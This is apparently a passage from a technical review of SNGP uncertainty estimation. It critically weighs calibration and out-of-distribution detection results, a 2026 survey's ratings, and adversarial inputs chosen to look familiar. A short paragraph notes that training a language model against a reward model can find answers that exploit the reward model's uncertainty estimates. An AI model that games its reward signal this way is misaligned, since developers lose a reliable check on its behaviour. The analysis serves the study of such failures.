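SNGP's strongest results are in calibration. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.030 with almost no change in accuracy, and on corrupted images SNGP was far better calibrated than the ensemble. However, Liu and colleagues chose SNGP's output scale by its log loss on held-out familiar images, which is a form of calibration. They didn't compare SNGP with a plain network that used temperature scaling, which would have provided similar tuning. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from uncertainty that varies with distance and how much from lower confidence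 overall.

Adding dropout to SNGP worsened its calibration on CIFAR-100 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although they write that combining SNGP with dropout or an ensemble improves every metric. ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.128 on clean images and from 0.060 to 0.116 on corrupted ones, probably because both methods lower confidence and together they lowered it too much.

A more recent test found no benefit from SNGP on corrupted images. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 19 types of corruption at five severity levels. Their method uses random Fourier features inside the network and treats the output of each attention layer as a Gaussian process. Attention layers combine information from different parts of the input. All the models had the same backbone and training procedure, and the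 results are averages over five runs.

| Severity | SNGP's accuracy | ECE, plain network | ECE, SNGP | ECE, random-feature attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 72.7% | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 69.3% | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 64.7% | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 0.131 | 0.132 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 50.8% | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.160 |

If all of a model's calibration error comes from overconfidence, we can estimate its average confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy. By our calculation, SNGP's confidence fell from about 0.79 on clean images to 0.72 at the highest severity, while its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. The plain network's confidence fell about as much, from 0.78 to 0.71.

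Mahfoozi and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less incentive to tune SNGP than its developers. The close match between SNGP and the plain network would make sense if their SNGP baseline had an output scale of 1, because the variance then divides the logits by at most 1.18, as shown earlier. Liu and colleagues used a much larger amplitude of 20 for CIFAR-10. Another possible reason is that corruption doesn't move images far in feature space, so even a large output scale would make little difference.

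The same study includes the comparison with temperature scaling that the 2022 results lack, although only on familiar data.

| Dataset | Plain network | With temperature scaling | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.156 |
| Partisan news articles | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.122 |
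| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.132 |

SNGP clearly improved calibration on two of the six datasets. On clothing images, temperature scaling achieved most of the same improvement by fitting a single number. SNGP was clearly better than temperature scaling only on house numbers, and it was slightly worse on all three text datasets.

None of these results measures the probabilities on truly unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues do calculate the ECE for CLINC on a mixture of valid and out-of-scope requests. It falls from 0.024 for the plain network to 0.014 for SNGP, but is hard to interpret because an out-of-scope request has no correct answer among the 150 services. A simpler check would be to compare the average confidence on OOD inputs with an even split between the classes, as Hein, Kristiadi and their colleagues did for other networks. The main SNGP results include only the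 AUROC for these inputs, which doesn't show how confident the model is.

### What a favourable survey rests on

Gillis and Trappenberg's July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, is much more positive about SNGP than these recent tests. They write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection with close to the computation of a single network, and call it "one of the strongest single-model methods".

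Their comparison table is more cautious, rating SNGP "medium to high" on both OOD detection and calibration, and ensembles "high". The evidence listed for SNGP's rating is the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues. The rating is a fair summary of that paper, since SNGP beat the ensemble on far OOD images and lost to it on near ones. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Liu and colleagues developed SNGP.

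Other ratings in the survey also differ from the later benchmark. Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace approximations "low" on OOD detection, but Hofman and colleagues found that a Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet. They rate DUQ and DDU "high" as a group, but DUQ scored below a plain network on CIFAR-10 (0.857 on near and 0.902 on far OOD inputs). Gillis and Trappenberg warn that such rankings depend on the dataset and the kind of shift, and that their ratings combine studies with different architectures. They recommend standard benchmark suites as an independent check on ratings that come mainly from a method's own developers.

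They also recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, which favours SNGP. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to train and run, so if SNGP performs nearly as well on a task, SNGP is the better choice where speed or memory is limited. However, temperature scaling takes even less computation, and it detected OOD inputs better than SNGP in the tests by Hofman and colleagues.

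### Practical use

An application needs an uncertainty threshold above which it rejects an input or refers it to a person. Developers usually have to set this threshold using only familiar data. Suppose the developers of a chatbot allow it to reject 5% of valid requests by mistake. Under the normal-score assumption, the CLINC results imply that SNGP would catch 84% of out-of-scope requests and a plain network 56% (calculated here). That improvement would matter to users, but the results come from one dataset and from the method's developers.

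The DNA task is closer to a medical application, since identifying bacteria can help diagnose infections. The classifier learned 10 types of bacteria and then had to recognise sequences from 60 others as unfamiliar. The dataset's creators separated the two groups by year of discovery to imitate how new species turn up over time. Liu and colleagues note that 60–80% of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes.

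If 70% of sequences come from unknown bacteria, an AUROC of 0.672 isn't enough for dependable use. At a threshold that accepts half of the known sequences, SNGP would also accept about 26% of the unknown ones, which would make up 55% of everything it accepts. With a plain network they would make up 59% (calculated here under the same assumption). In both cases, more than half of the accepted sequences would get a wrong label.

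These tests also use fairly small networks by current standards. The language tests use BERT, and the largest image tests use a ResNet-50 or a small vision transformer. None of the tests puts a random-feature output layer on a large language model or on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training.

### Inputs chosen to look familiar

A benchmark draws its OOD inputs at random, but an attacker can choose inputs that fool the detector, even without knowing the network's weights. SNGP's AUROC on house numbers is 0.96. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed before, the average OOD image has an uncertainty score about 2.5 standard deviations above that of the average familiar image. The lowest score among 100 random OOD images will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the OOD average, so the attacker can expect to find one that looks as familiar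 as a typical training image. The most familiar-looking of 1,000 OOD images would look more familiar than about 78% of the truly familiar images (calculated here).

Training a language model against a reward model can produce this kind of search without any attacker, because the training favours whichever answers score highest. A good average result on random out-of-distribution inputs is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's uncertainty estimates would be reliable during that training.

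An attacker who has the weights can do more, by adjusting an image's pixels until its features match those of a training example. The output layer then gives both images the same output, as with feature collapse. If the image's features start at a distance Δ from the training example's, and spectral normalization ensures that the network stretches distances by at most a factor of L₂, the attacker has to change the image by at least Δ/L₂. With the 12 blocks and α = 0.9 considered earlier, L₂ is about 2,200, so the required change could be tiny. Even a much smaller L₂ would rule out only small changes, and an attacker who starts from an unfamiliar image may be free to make large ones (worked out here).
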